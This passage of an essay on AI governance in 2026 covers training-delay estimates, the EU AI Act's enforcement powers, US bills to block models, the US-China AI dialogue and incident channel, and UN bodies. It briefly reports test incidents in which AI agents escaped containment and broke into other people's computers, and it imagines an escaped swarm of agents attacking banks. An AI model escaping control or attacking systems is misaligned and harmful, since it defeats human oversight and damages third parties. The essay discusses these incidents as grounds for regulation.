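A 14-day wait gains more time than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model, so it slows the feedback loop repeatedly. Even so, a 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is small because the model already in use is only slightly worse than the one that has to wait.

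All these figures come from a model of something that has never happened, and they could be badly wrong. The estimate for the training delay also assumes that the danger comes from later models. If the postponed model is the first really dangerous one, starting it six weeks late could delay the danger by up to six weeks. Anthropic's main aim was to have better security and alignment in place when training begins, and its engineers get at least six more weeks for that work, even if the delay barely changes the date of superintelligence.

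If the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, as estimated, the company keeps most of its technical lead, but it may still lose customers by having a new product six weeks late. The delay could therefore be commercially expensive, as Amodei says, even if the forecasters are right that it hardly slows the race to superintelligence.

Lifland draws nearly the opposite lesson from China's progress. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot gain the time alone. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei fears that a pause would let China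 win, and neither he nor Lifland can show how Beijing would respond.

### The European Union's new powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger legal powers over frontier models than any American agency. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model creates "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these more capable models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

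The EU took more than five years to make its rules on general-purpose AI models enforceable. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had used a large language model, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. The duties on general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A new law proposed in December 2026 that took equally long would be enforceable in the spring of 2032.

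If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it fell sixteenfold in the 32 months between the political agreement and the start of enforcement. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would by then have needed about 6 × 10^23, far below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

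The EU was slow to pass the law, which fits Amodei's complaint that political institutions are as slow as Treebeard, but it only had to pass it once. A regulator that already has the necessary powers can respond to an incident within months. By mid-October, about ten weeks after gaining its powers, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

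Both companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. However, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test takes place in the real world if agents break into other people's computers, whatever the testers intended. The companies could reply that they had set up a simulation and that it failed. Their case would be weaker for any model they were already selling in Europe at the time.

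The outcome matters beyond these incidents because companies do the most important work towards AGI before they release anything. A company could in principle use a model to build its successor without ever selling either. If the exemption covers such work, the strongest AI law in force applies only after the most dangerous stage. The Commission would also have trouble stopping a training run in an American data centre. It could threaten fines and the loss of a large market, which might persuade a company that wants European customers but not one that cares only about reaching superintelligence first.

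This dispute is about how far the law reaches, not about China's progress. The exemption protects scientific research. The EU has less to lose than the United States from slowing the leading projects, because none of them is European.

### Who could block a model in the United States

The United States has no comparable law. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)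 sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive and notes that the accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

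The American bill would have let the government block a model only after convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The European Commission can restrict a model without going to court first if its own evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, though the developer can challenge the decision in court afterwards.

A court test protects companies from officials who act on a whim or favour a competitor, and makes a government explain itself in public. But it is hard to see how anyone could meet this test in time. Experts disagree about whether existing methods can show that a model is dangerous, let alone that a catastrophe is imminent. The strongest evidence might be an incident that had already happened. Amodei himself thought the swarm of agents showed what might be possible in six to 12 months, which a judge might well not call imminent.

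By the end of November Amodei was asking for more than the leaked bill contained. In the passages that Lifland quotes, he wants government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test every frontier model. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is "unacceptable". This power would cover the internal work that the European exemption may leave out. A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on both points, Amodei now opposes any broad override of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

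Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects fierce arguments about each decision, because the science of measuring risk is poor. He would rather limit the compute that companies may use for AI research. Officials could measure that compute as they would under Scher and colleagues' treaty, though companies would still dispute what counts as research.

Trump treats rivalry with China as a reason to avoid AI rules, which explains much of the American government's restraint. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions because it is ahead and has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills for that purpose.

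### The American and Chinese texts

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described an exchange at the mid-September talks as the first dialogue on AI within those negotiations. At the same talks, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, which ended with the two governments agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

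The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. The Chinese government published its own the next day, in a list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs titled *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com quotes the wording of both sides:

| | American text | Chinese text |
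|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts hardly differ except in their name for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". This could matter because Katzke and Futerman, among others, hope for an agreement that restricts superintelligence but not ordinary AI. If American officials use "super intelligence" for both a translation program and a system that could overpower armies, negotiators will need another term for what they want to forbid.

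Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody knows what notice each side would have to give the other. A government might not want to report that one of its companies had lost control of a model, particularly to the country most likely to exploit the news.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit weapons, but it gave the leaders a quick way to explain an accident. An AI channel could be useful in the same way, though it would not show either government what the other was training. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks, a call might persuade Beijing that nobody had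 ordered the attack.

The agreement does not limit training, count chips or provide for inspections. It covers part of the second stage in Scher and colleagues' path to a treaty, but omits that stage's advance notice of large training runs and most of the first stage. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They signalled closeness, according to Ng, although the American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. Amodei recommends combining export controls with cooperation on safety, but each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to keep China behind. The presidents had also planned a fourth meeting for 2026, at a summit in the United States.

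### Global rules and the United Nations

The Trump administration welcomed a dialogue with China but ruled out anything like an international agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He added that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios objected to international control itself, so his objection would apply even if China fell far behind.

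China sounded more willing. During his visit to Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries guard together against the misuse of AI. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). On 23 October Wang went further, calling for talks with the United States on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wanted AI to remain under human control.

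These statements committed China to little. Wang proposed no limit on Chinese companies and offered no inspections. As Dodge and Hochberg argue, a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would slow the leader. But the United States could find out whether China was serious only by making a concrete offer, such as mutual visits to data centres, and an administration that rejects global rules in principle is unlikely to make one.

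The United Nations has only an advisory role. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting for governments to discuss AI. Neither can inspect a data centre or limit a training run, and both cover only non-military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against. Because the United States and China can both veto binding measures in the Security Council, an agreement with inspections would have to start with them. By early December, neither had publicly offered to let the other check what its companies were training.
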